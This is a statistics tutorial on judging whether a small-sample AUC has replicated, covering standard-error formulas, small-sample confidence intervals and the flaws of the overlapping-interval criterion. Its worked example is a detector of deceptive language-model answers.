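# How to judge whether an AUC from a small sample has replicated

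## What does an AUC measure, and what counts as replicating one?

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a test, statistical model or AI system tells two groups of cases apart. Positive cases have the property of interest, such as a tumour, a lie or an invented fact, and negative cases lack it. The system gives each case a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is also called the AUROC or, often in clinical research, the c-statistic. Radiologists widely adopted it around 1980 to compare imaging methods, and AI developers now report it for detectors of deception and hallucination (a language model confidently stating something false).

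Many of these AUCs come from a few dozen cases. An AUC from so small a sample can differ substantially from the value a large sample would give, so a second study is important, and so is the rule for deciding whether it agrees with the first. One common rule counts a result as replicated when the two studies' 95% confidence intervals overlap. To judge that rule, a reader needs to know how an AUC is calculated and exactly what the second study repeated.

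### From scores to an area

Suppose a detector scores seven answers from a language model, with higher scores for more suspicious answers. The three deceptive answers (the positives) score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The four honest ones (the negatives) score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each positive with each negative gives twelve pairs. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the positive outscores the negative, which here is 9/12, or 0.75.

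Hanley and McNeil (1982) set out this pair-by-pair scoring for radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. A pair scores 1 if it is in the right order, 0 if it is in the wrong order, and ½ if it is tied. Recent work such as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) still includes the half credit in the formal definition. If the lowest positive in the example had scored 0.5 instead of 0.4, it would have tied with one negative, and the AUC would have been 9.5/12, or about 0.79.

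The measure's name comes from a graph. To turn scores into decisions, a user picks a threshold and flags every case that scores at or above it. Each threshold gives a sensitivity, which is the share of positives flagged, and a false positive rate, which is the share of negatives wrongly flagged. The values for the seven answers are as follows.

| Flag every score of at least | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged |
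|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. In this example the curve is a staircase, and each negative adds a strip one quarter wide beneath it. The height of each strip is the share of positives that outscore that negative, so the four heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. Their total area is 0.75, the same as before, because adding up the strips is another way of counting the pairs.

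An AUC of 1.0 means every positive outscores every negative, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the system tends to score negatives above positives. Hanley and McNeil also relate the AUC to an older kind of experiment, in which a reader sees one image from a diseased patient and one from a healthy patient and has to say which is which. The AUC is the long-run share of correct answers. This holds whatever the shapes of the two score distributions, because only the order of the scores matters.

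### What the number leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it does not measure calibration, which is how well those probabilities match actual frequencies. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman could then have an estimated risk above 1%, so a clinic that used the commonly recommended threshold of 10% would refer nobody for advanced surgery.

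An AUC also doesn't measure performance at a chosen threshold. A second detector might put two of the three deceptive answers above all the honest ones, and the third above only the lowest honest one. It would also get nine of the twelve pairs right (4 + 4 + 1), so its AUC would also be 0.75, but its ROC curve would cross the first detector's. A user who can tolerate no false alarms would catch two deceptive answers with the second detector and only one with the first. A user who must catch all three would wrongly flag three honest answers with the second detector and two with the first.

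Third, the AUC does not reflect how common positives are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. If half of 1,000 answers are deceptive, it flags 400 deceptive and 50 honest answers, and a flag is right about 89% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are deceptive, it flags 8 deceptive and 99 honest answers, and a flag is right about 7% of the time. The AUC is the same in both settings, so several researchers have called it misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because the AUC measures discrimination (the separation of the two groups), and nobody should expect it to reflect prevalence or the consequences of errors too. For the same reason, they add, no AUC value is enough to call a model "useful". This seems right. A replicated AUC of 0.85 would establish that a detector ranks well, but not whether anyone should deploy it.

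### The AUC in the sample and the true AUC

The 0.75 above describes seven answers, but a user wants to know how well the detector ranks answers of that kind in general. Hanley and McNeil call the AUC that an infinite sample would give the "true" area, and treat the sample's AUC as an estimate of it. The difference between the two is sampling error. Nobody can observe this error without knowing the true area, but statisticians can work out how large it usually is.

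Their calculation rests on a thought experiment in which you draw many fresh samples of the same size from the same source and compute the AUC of each. The AUCs will scatter around the true value, and the standard error is the typical size of that scatter. The standard deviation of the scores instead describes how much single cases differ from one another. Adding cases shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* ranks confusing the two among the most frequent mistakes in data entry for meta-analyses.

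In practice a researcher has one sample and estimates the standard error from it with a formula that depends mainly on the AUC and the numbers of positives and negatives. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a five-point scale. The AUC was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032. The scans make 2,958 pairs, but the formula allows for the fact that these are not independent observations, since each scan appears in dozens of pairs.

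A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which for the CT scans gives about 0.83 to 0.96. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them would, on average, contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the method, and any single interval either contains the true value or does not. The interval also does not predict where the next study's estimate will fall, because that estimate will have its own sampling error.

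Trained people often misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. Another team has criticised the wording of that test, so the 2% may exaggerate the problem, but studies with other questions also found high error rates. These errors matter for replication because people who misunderstand one interval will carry the mistake into any rule based on two.

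The last basic tool is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a given hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the analysis hold. One such hypothesis is that the detector's scores carry no information and its true AUC is 0.5. In that case, any three of the seven ranks would be equally likely to belong to the three deceptive answers. There are 35 ways to pick three ranks from seven, and 7 of them put nine or more pairs in the right order, which gives an AUC of at least 0.75. The p-value is therefore 7/35, or 0.20, meaning that an uninformative detector would do this well on seven such answers one time in five. The p-value doubles to 0.40 if AUCs equally far below 0.5 also count as extreme.

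A p-value of 0.20 does not mean that the detector has a 20% chance of being useless. Nor does a large p-value show that the tested hypothesis is true, because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, the same data would also fit many other hypotheses. Besides testing whether the true AUC is 0.5, a researcher can test whether it is 0.8, or whether two studies have the same true AUC, and these tests can lead to different conclusions.

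All of these tools account for chance in which cases are sampled. They assume that the sampling was close to random and that nobody chose the analysis for its result. *Confidence intervals*, a primer for physicians, likewise says that the concept of sampling error supposes an ideal random sample in which pure chance is the only source of deviation. If a detector's developers tried ten versions and reported the best one, the second assumption fails, but the confidence interval will look no different from a valid one.

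### Three things called replication

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found no universally accepted definition of reproducibility. Some authors require a new team, others new data or a new analysis, and "agreement" between results can mean anything from identical numbers to matching conclusions. The review collected 50 metrics, each suited to a different question.

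A true AUC is specific to one system and one source of cases, so it may change if either changes.

In the narrowest design, a team runs the same fixed system, without retraining or adjustment, on fresh cases from the same source. For a deception detector, those might be new questions from the same generator, put to the same language model. The true AUC is then the same in both studies, and the replication tests whether the first estimate was close to it. If the original cases played no part in building or choosing the detector, only sampling error should make the two results differ.

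In a second design, a team follows the published description but collects its own training data and trains its own detector. The new detector has its own true AUC, even if the code is identical. Such a study tests whether the method reliably produces good detectors, which is often what readers of a methods paper care about. But a low AUC is harder to interpret here, because the original figure may have been a fluke, it may have been accurate for a detector that happened to turn out better than most, or the second team may have departed from the method without noticing.

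The remaining design tests the same system in a new setting, such as another hospital or answers from a different language model, to see whether its performance carries over. Clinical researchers call this external validation. The ADNEX study, for example, used women recruited between 2015 and 2019 to validate a model that its developers had built on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. If the AUC drops in such a study, the original estimate may still have been correct for the original setting.

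The distinction between the first design and the last is not sharp. Van Calster and colleagues count a validation as external if its data come from a different time period, so new cases collected at the same hospital some years later may not come from quite the same source. Replications also tend to change several things at once. When a new team retrains a detector and tests it on a different language model, a lower AUC has at least three possible causes, and the AUC alone is not enough to distinguish them.

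### A detector tested three times

In a hypothetical case, a team builds a detector of deceptive answers and tests it on 20 deceptive and 20 honest ones. The AUC is 0.85, so the detector ranks 340 of the 400 deceptive-honest pairs in the right order. Two other teams then repeat the test, each with 20 new deceptive and 20 new honest answers. Replication A gives an AUC of 0.65 (260 pairs), and Replication B gives 0.55 (220 pairs).

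We assume for now that both teams ran the unchanged detector on answers from the same source, and that none of the original 40 answers was used to build it. All three studies then estimate the same true AUC, each from 40 cases. Replication A's AUC was 0.20 below the original. Replication B's was 0.30 below, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

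## How uncertain is an AUC estimated from a few dozen cases?

The original study's AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.062. The AUC is computed from 400 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they come from only 40 answers. A single honest answer with an unusually high score can cause as many as 20 pairs to be ranked in the wrong order. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 0.018.

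### The Hanley–McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for this. Write A for the true AUC, m for the number of positives and n for the number of negatives. The square of the standard error, called the variance, is

[ A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / mn

The AUC is an average over mn pairs, and the formula gives its variance, allowing for the fact that the pairs are related. A single pair is either right or wrong, so its variance is A(1 − A). Each pair shares its negative with m − 1 other pairs. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outscore the same randomly chosen negative. If the two comparisons were independent, this probability would be A², so Q₁ − A² measures how strongly pairs with a common negative tend to be right or wrong together. Q₂ is the probability that a randomly chosen positive outscores two randomly chosen negatives,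 and Q₂ − A² measures the same tendency in pairs with a common positive.

Q₁ and Q₂ depend on the shapes of the two score distributions, which a reader of a published AUC rarely knows. Hanley and McNeil tried normal, gamma and exponential distributions and found that the standard error hardly changed. They settled on the exponential, which errs slightly on the cautious side for AUCs of 0.8 or more and gives simple expressions:

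Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For the original study, A is 0.85 and each class has 20 cases. Q₁ is then 0.85/1.15, or 0.7391, Q₂ is 1.445/1.85, or 0.7811, and A² is 0.7225. The numerator is 0.1275 + 19 × 0.0166 + 19 × 0.0586, or about 1.556. The two terms for shared cases make up more than nine-tenths of it. Dividing the numerator by 400 gives a variance of 0.00389, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.062. The same steps give the standard errors of the replications.

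| Study | AUC | Standard error | AUC ± 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.062 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Replication A | 0.65 | 0.087 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| Replication B | 0.55 | 0.092 | 0.37 to 0.73 |

All three studies used 40 answers, but the replications have larger standard errors than the original because the standard error is smallest for AUCs close to 1. The standard error also shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.044 with 40 cases per class and 0.036 with 60.

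### The rarer class limits precision

Deceptive answers are often scarce and honest ones plentiful, but adding more honest answers only partly reduces the uncertainty in the AUC. When both classes are fairly large, the variance is close to (Q₁ − A²)/n + (Q₂ − A²)/m, where n is the number of honest answers and m is the number of deceptive ones. Adding honest answers shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second.

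If the original team had kept its 20 deceptive answers but collected 2,000 honest ones, the AUC's standard error would have fallen only from 0.062 to 0.054. Doubling both classes to 40 would have lowered it to 0.044 with only 80 answers in total.

The exponential model exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it spreads the positives' scores more widely than the negatives'. If both classes had normally distributed scores with the same spread, the 2,020 answers would give a standard error of about 0.042, and 80 answers split evenly between the classes would give about the same. A study's total sample size can therefore be very misleading, and a reader should look for the size of the smaller class.

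### DeLong's method

Anyone can apply the Hanley–McNeil formula to a published result, but a researcher who has the individual scores can avoid assuming a distribution. The usual method is that of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), and *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics* (Kampf, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) gives its steps.

In the seven answers used earlier to introduce the AUC, the positives scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the negatives scored 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares of negatives that each positive outscores are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The shares of positives that outscore each negative are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, which are also the heights of the four strips under the ROC curve. Both lists average 0.75, the AUC.

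The spread within each list shows how much the AUC depends on which cases were sampled. The squared distances of the positives' shares from 0.75 add up to 0.125. Dividing by 3 × 2 (the number of positives times one less than that) gives 0.0208. The squared distances for the negatives add up to 0.3056, and dividing by 4 × 3 gives 0.0255. The variance of the AUC is the sum of these, 0.0463, and its square root is a standard error of 0.215. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.205 for the same data, so the two methods agree well even in a sample this small.

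DeLong's interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors. Kampf and colleagues prove that it is identical to the older Mann–Whitney interval when no scores are tied. Researchers had reported the two under separate names, and one study had compared them as competing methods.

### Where plus or minus 1.96 standard errors fails

For the seven answers, DeLong's interval runs from 0.33 to 1.17, although no AUC can exceed 1. Software often trims the upper limit to 1, which hides the problem. The method assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, but AUCs from small samples scatter unevenly. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, the estimates had a longer tail towards 0.5, and this skew increased as the true AUC approached 1.

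The formula also underestimates the standard error when the observed AUC is too high, so inflated estimates come with intervals that are too short. Suppose the true AUC is 0.85 and a team with 20 cases per class observes 0.95. The formula gives a standard error of 0.036, and the resulting interval, 0.88 to 1.02, misses the true value. If the team instead observes 0.75, which is equally far from the true value, the standard error is 0.078 and the interval, 0.60 to 0.90, contains 0.85.

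Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb uses the number of fully independent pairs that would give the same standard error. If that number multiplied by the share of pairs in the wrong order is below 5, the symmetric interval is unreliable. The original study has 400 pairs, 15% of them in the wrong order, and its standard error matches that of about 33 independent pairs. The product is about 4.9, just below the cutoff.

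To measure an interval's coverage, a researcher picks a true AUC, simulates thousands of samples and counts how often the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated 10,000 samples for each setting. With 20 cases per class and a true AUC of 0.9, the Mann–Whitney interval had 89% coverage, and two other common intervals had 88% and 90%. With 10 cases per class, Kampf and colleagues found that DeLong's interval had 90% coverage when the true AUC was about 0.76. When the true AUC was about 0.92, coverage fell to 79%, so the interval missed the true value about one time in five, seriously understating the uncertainty.

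DeLong's method fails when the observed AUC is 1. Every share in its two lists then equals 1, so the distances and the standard error are all zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Kampf and colleagues give a real example, a regression model that used 648 electrocardiogram measurements to predict coronary artery disease. In a subsample of 100 examinations, the model separated its own training patients perfectly, and all four interval methods in the comparison returned 1 to 1. Perfect training results are a symptom of overfitting, which these intervals don't measure. On the test patients, the model's AUC was 0.378, worse than guessing.

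### Better intervals for small samples

The simplest way to keep the 95% confidence interval for an AUC between 0 and 1 is to calculate it on the logit scale. The logit of an AUC, A, is log(A / (1 − A)), which can be any real number but always converts back to a value between 0 and 1. The steps are to take the logit of the observed AUC, divide the AUC's standard error by A(1 − A) to convert it to the logit scale, add and subtract 1.96 times the converted error, and turn both limits back into AUCs.

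For the original study, the logit of 0.85 is 1.735 and the converted standard error is 0.062/0.1275, or about 0.489. The interval on the logit scale runs from 0.776 to 2.694, which converts back to AUCs of 0.68 to 0.94. This is lower at both ends than the plain interval of 0.73 to 0.97, as it should be given the uneven scatter. The intervals for the replications change less, to 0.47 to 0.80 and 0.37 to 0.72.

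In Kottas and colleagues' simulations with equal class sizes, the logit interval contained the true AUC 95% to 96% of the time at every combination of sample size and AUC. *Permutation Tests and Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the ROC-Curve* (Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke, 2014) tested samples as small as five cases per class. At that size, the logit interval's coverage came close to 100%, so it was much wider than necessary. Plain intervals were much too narrow with ten or fewer cases per class.

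Pauly and colleagues propose replacing 1.96 with multipliers computed from the data. Their procedure pools all the scores, shuffles them between the two classes, and records how many standard errors the shuffled AUC lies from 0.5. After 10,000 shuffles, the endpoints of the middle 95% of the recorded values become the multipliers. On the logit scale, this removed most of the excess width. The procedure seems the best choice for someone with raw scores and very few cases, but a reader who has only the published AUC cannot use it.

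The logit interval can't be calculated when separation is perfect, because the logit of 1 is infinite. Robert Newcombe's 2006 interval still works in that case. It uses the Hanley–McNeil formula to calculate the standard error at each possible true AUC, rather than only at the observed AUC, and keeps every value that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed AUC. If the classes differ in size, the average of the two sizes replaces both m and n in the formula's numerator. For the original study, the interval is 0.68 to 0.93, almost the same as on the logit scale. If the detector had separated its 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers perfectly, the interval would have been 0.90 to 1.

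Another fallback assumes that the scores in both classes follow normal distributions. *Binormal confidence intervals for AUC in R* (Held and Rueeger, 2019) suggests it for small samples in which the ordinary interval fails. It uses the distance between the two class averages, so it still works when the classes don't overlap, and it distinguishes a wide gap from a narrow one. For an AUC of 0.85 with 20 cases per class and equal spreads, it gives an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.93. This is narrower than the logit interval, partly because this version treats the spread of the scores as known. Scores from a language model may be far from normal, and 20 cases are too few to check.

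Kottas and colleagues proposed a modified interval that requires only the AUC, A, and the total number of cases, N. It uses a variance of A(1 − A)/(0.75N − 1), and its coverage was 93% to 94% in small samples with equal classes. But the formula does not account for class imbalance. With nine negative cases for every positive one, its median coverage fell to 76%, while that of the logit interval was only slightly below 95%. A version with a small-sample correction gives an interval even when the AUC is 1, but with 40 cases that interval would run from 0.9875 to 1, which is implausibly narrow.

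The bootstrap is popular because it needs no formula. It resamples the observed positives and negatives separately, with replacement, so some cases can repeat and others can be left out. It then computes the AUC and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. But resampling cannot produce cases unlike those in the sample. If every observed positive scores above every observed negative, every resample has an AUC of 1, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. With only three positives, one resample in nine contains three copies of the same positive.

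Most methods treat the class sizes as fixed in advance, yet a team that collects 40 answers often cannot know how many will be deceptive. The newest proposal, from Kampf and colleagues, treats this split as random and gives two intervals, one on the plain scale and one on the logit scale. With 2,000 cases they match DeLong's interval, but with few cases they are shorter and contain the true AUC much less often. In a simulation with 20 test cases, a random split and a true AUC near 0.7, their coverage was about 73%, compared with 91% or 92% for DeLong's. With 10 cases in each class and a true AUC of about 0.92, the new intervals almost never contained the true value. The idea is sensible, but its mathematics holds only for large samples, so it doesn't help with a few dozen cases.

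These differences matter most when samples are small or the AUC is near 1. In a worked example from *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, nine methods gave lower limits between 0.787 and 0.802 and upper limits between 0.909 and 0.936. For a few dozen cases per class, the logit interval is a good default, and Newcombe's interval can replace it when the classes are perfectly separated.

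However, all of these intervals describe one finished detector. If another team trains its own version, random variation in the training data adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Kampf and colleagues simulated this with 800 training cases, 200 test cases and 100 predictors. DeLong's interval covered the fitted model's AUC 95% of the time, but covered the correct model's AUC only 68% of the time.

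### Ten patients with leukaemia

A 2018 study shows how far a very small sample can mislead. Researchers built a model on 44 leukaemia patients to predict relapse from measurements of single cells, then tested it on another 10. Three of the 10 relapsed. The model had placed those three in its high-risk group and the other seven in its low-risk group, so the AUC was 1.

Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, found this result too good to be true and simulated how often one like it would arise by chance. He drew normally distributed scores for patients with and without a relapse, spacing the two group averages so that the true AUC was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Each simulated study had 3, 100 or 500 relapses, and about 30% of its patients relapsed. He repeated each setting 100,000 times.

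| | True AUC 0.7 | True AUC 0.8 | True AUC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 positives, 7 negatives: AUC of exactly 1 | 6% | 15% | 35% |
| 3 positives, 7 negatives: AUC below 0.5 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 positives, 7 negatives: 95% range | 0.29 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 100 positives, 233 negatives: 95% range | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| 500 positives, 1,167 negatives: 95% range | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

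With ten patients, a mediocre model with a true AUC of 0.7 looks perfect about once in 16 attempts and worse than guessing about once in seven. Steyerberg calls validation on this scale "merely window-dressing". Even scores with no information would perfectly separate three patients from the other seven once in 120 attempts.

Perfect separation of the ten patients is nearly six times as likely with a true AUC of 0.9 as with 0.7, so the result is some evidence for the higher value. But ten patients are too few to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. Newcombe's interval, which runs from about 0.60 to 1, would have been a fair summary of the result.

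In the row for 100 relapses, estimates for a model with a true AUC of 0.8 still range from 0.75 to 0.85. Steyerberg regards 100 relapses as a minimum.

### Standard errors for common sample sizes

With 20 cases per class, an observed AUC of 0.8 is compatible with true values from the low 0.6s to about 0.9. The table below applies the Hanley–McNeil formula to classes of equal size. The plain interval is the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, even when a limit falls outside the possible range of 0 to 1. The logit interval is calculated with the same standard error converted to the logit scale. When the classes are unequal, the row for the smaller class gives a cautious first estimate of the uncertainty.

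| AUC | Cases per class | Standard error | Plain 95% interval | Logit 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.119 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 0.43 to 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.083 | 0.54 to 0.86 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.052 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.026 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
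| 0.8 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.074 | 0.75 to 1.05 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.051 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
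| 0.9 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

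## Do overlapping confidence intervals show that an AUC has replicated?

By the overlap criterion, both replications of the deception detector succeeded. The original AUC of 0.85 has a plain 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.97, and Replication A's interval of 0.48 to 0.82 covers a good part of that range. Replication B's AUC was only 0.55, but its interval ends at 0.730, just above the original's lower limit of 0.728. If B had ranked 219 pairs correctly instead of 220, the intervals would not have overlapped and the replication would have counted as a failure.

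A direct test of the difference between the original and B gives a p-value of about 0.007. B therefore meets the criterion for replication even though sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

### Why touching intervals already disagree

Call the two standard errors s₁ and s₂. The interval around the higher AUC extends down by 1.96s₁, and the interval around the lower one extends up by 1.96s₂. They fail to overlap only if the gap between the AUCs is larger than

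1.96(s₁ + s₂)

A difference test uses the standard error of the gap itself. When the studies are independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(s₁² + s₂²), and the test finds a difference at the 5% level if the gap is larger than

1.96√(s₁² + s₂²)

The second threshold is always lower, for the same reason that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. The overlap criterion in effect allows for the original AUC to be 1.96 standard errors too high and the replication AUC to be 1.96 standard errors too low at the same time, which seldom happens when the studies are independent.

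If both AUCs have standard error s, their 95% confidence intervals overlap until the gap between the AUCs reaches 3.92s, but the gap is statistically significant once it exceeds 2.77s. Judging by overlap would therefore count a gap between those values as a replication even though the AUCs differ significantly. When the intervals just touch, the gap is 2.77 times its own standard error, which gives p ≈ 0.006, not the 0.05 that many readers assume.

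Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap method with the standard test for pairs of independent, approximately normal estimates. Any difference that is significant by the overlap method is also significant by the standard test, but the reverse does not hold, so the overlap method misses real differences more often. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, used algebra and simulations and also arrived at a figure of about 0.006 for equal standard errors.

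The mistake is common in print. Radean's *The Significance of Differences Interval* reports that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in 22 health-science journals that used or recommended the overlap method. Radean also surveyed the 2016 articles in two leading political science journals. In 55% of the studies, the intervals overlapped and the article gave no other information to settle whether the estimates differed. Most of these authors wanted to know whether two estimates were different. Claiming replication because intervals overlap goes further, since it treats the absence of a visible difference as evidence of agreement.

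Cumming (2009), in *Inference by eye*, offers a better way to read the same plot, which is to measure the overlap as a fraction of the average length of the two overlapping interval arms. An overlap of about half an arm corresponds to p ≈ 0.05, and an overlap of a whole arm to p ≈ 0.2. If the intervals only touch, p is about 0.01 or less, and if there is a gap of half an arm, p is about 0.001. These benchmarks are slightly cautious, to allow for samples as small as ten and for one interval being up to twice as wide as the other.

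In the running example, the intervals for the original and Replication A overlap by 0.09, and the two arms average 0.15. The overlap is a little over half the average arm, so p should be slightly above 0.05. The difference test gives p = 0.06. Cumming found that the rule also works for the lopsided intervals around proportions and correlations, but advises checking it for each new kind of estimate.

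The overlap criterion also fails with logit intervals, although they are better behaved. Converting both intervals to another scale never changes whether they overlap, so the same algebra applies with the standard errors on the logit scale. The original's logit interval starts at 0.68 and B's ends at 0.72, so they overlap more clearly than before, yet the difference test on the logit scale gives p ≈ 0.012. With logit intervals, even a replication AUC of 0.515 would meet the criterion.

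### Studies of different precision

The overlap rule errs most when the two standard errors are equal. If one is much larger than the other, s₁ + s₂ is only slightly more than √(s₁² + s₂²), and the overlap rule nearly matches a test of the difference. *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals* (Maghsoodloo and Huang, 2010) gives formulas for the overlap rule's error rate and for the confidence level at which non-overlap would match a 5% test.

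| Larger standard error ÷ smaller | True replications whose 95% intervals fail to overlap | Confidence level that would make this 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 92.7% |

The error rate rises slowly as the ratio increases. At similar AUCs, a ratio of 2 means that one study has about four times as many cases as the other, and a ratio of 5 means about 25 times as many. A replication with 500 cases per class would bring the criterion closer to a proper test of an original with 20, but most replications are far less than 25 times the size of the original. The ratio for the original and Replication B is about 1.5, which is near the top of the table.

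Cumming describes a drawing by the statistician John Sall that works for every ratio. Each estimate is the centre of a circle whose radius is one arm of its 95% interval. If the circles cross at right angles, p is exactly 0.05, because the two radii and the line between the estimates then form a right-angled triangle. If the circles overlap more, p is larger.

### How often a failed replication passes

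Suppose the detector's true AUC was 0.85 in the original setting but is only 0.65 in the new one, and each study has 20 cases per class. The standard errors are 0.062 and 0.087, so the 95% confidence intervals overlap unless the observed gap exceeds 0.293, which is 1.96 times the sum of the standard errors. The observed gap varies around 0.20 with a standard error of 0.107, which puts the threshold 0.87 standard errors above the mean. Assuming a normal distribution, the gap would fall below the threshold 81% of the time, and anyone judging by overlap would then conclude that the AUC had replicated.

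If the true AUC were 0.5, meaning the detector was guessing, the gap would centre on 0.35 with a standard error of 0.112. The threshold would be 0.303, and about 34% of replications would still pass.

Both calculations treat the standard errors as fixed, but in practice each team estimates its own from its observed AUC. Recomputing the intervals for each possible pair of results, and allowing for the uneven scatter of high AUCs, gives about 77% and 32%. A useless detector would still appear to replicate an AUC of 0.85 about one time in three.

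The simpler method gives the following pass rates for other sample sizes, all with an original true AUC of 0.85. The last two columns show the share of replications in which a difference test is not significant at the 5% level. The figures for ten cases per class are only rough.

| Cases per class in each study | Intervals overlap, true AUC now 0.65 | Intervals overlap, true AUC now 0.5 | No significant difference, true AUC now 0.65 | No significant difference, true AUC now 0.5 |
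|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 70% | 75% | 41% |
| 20 | 81% | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| 50 | 41% | 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 100 | 7% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| 200 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Overlap is an easier test to pass with smaller samples, because their confidence intervals are wider. If two studies observe AUCs of 0.85 and 0.65 with 20 cases per class, the intervals overlap and the result counts as a replication. The intervals still overlap with 42 cases per class, but not with 43 or more. With 200 per class, they run from 0.81 to 0.89 and from 0.60 to 0.70, so the same two AUCs would not count as a replication.

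The overlap test gives absurd results when replications are very small or very large. With ten cases per class, an observed AUC of 0.5 would count as replicating an original of 0.85. With 4,000 per class, an AUC of 0.83 would count as a failure, although the detector works just as well for most purposes. The test also gives a team that wants its result to survive a reason to hope for small replications, which a standard of evidence should not do.

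### What can be said for the rule

The criterion's one real strength is that it rarely rejects a true replication. If the true AUC is 0.85 in both studies, the intervals overlap about 99% of the time, even with 20 cases per class. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, found much the same for asymmetric intervals. They drew pairs of samples from the same skewed population 10,000 times, and in a typical setting the 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of the pairs.

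Confidence intervals that do not overlap are therefore strong evidence of a difference. With 20 cases per class, non-overlap is roughly thirty times as likely when the true AUC has fallen from 0.85 to 0.65 as when it has stayed the same. If the studies are independent and the intervals are sound, readers can safely conclude that something other than sampling error contributed to the difference.

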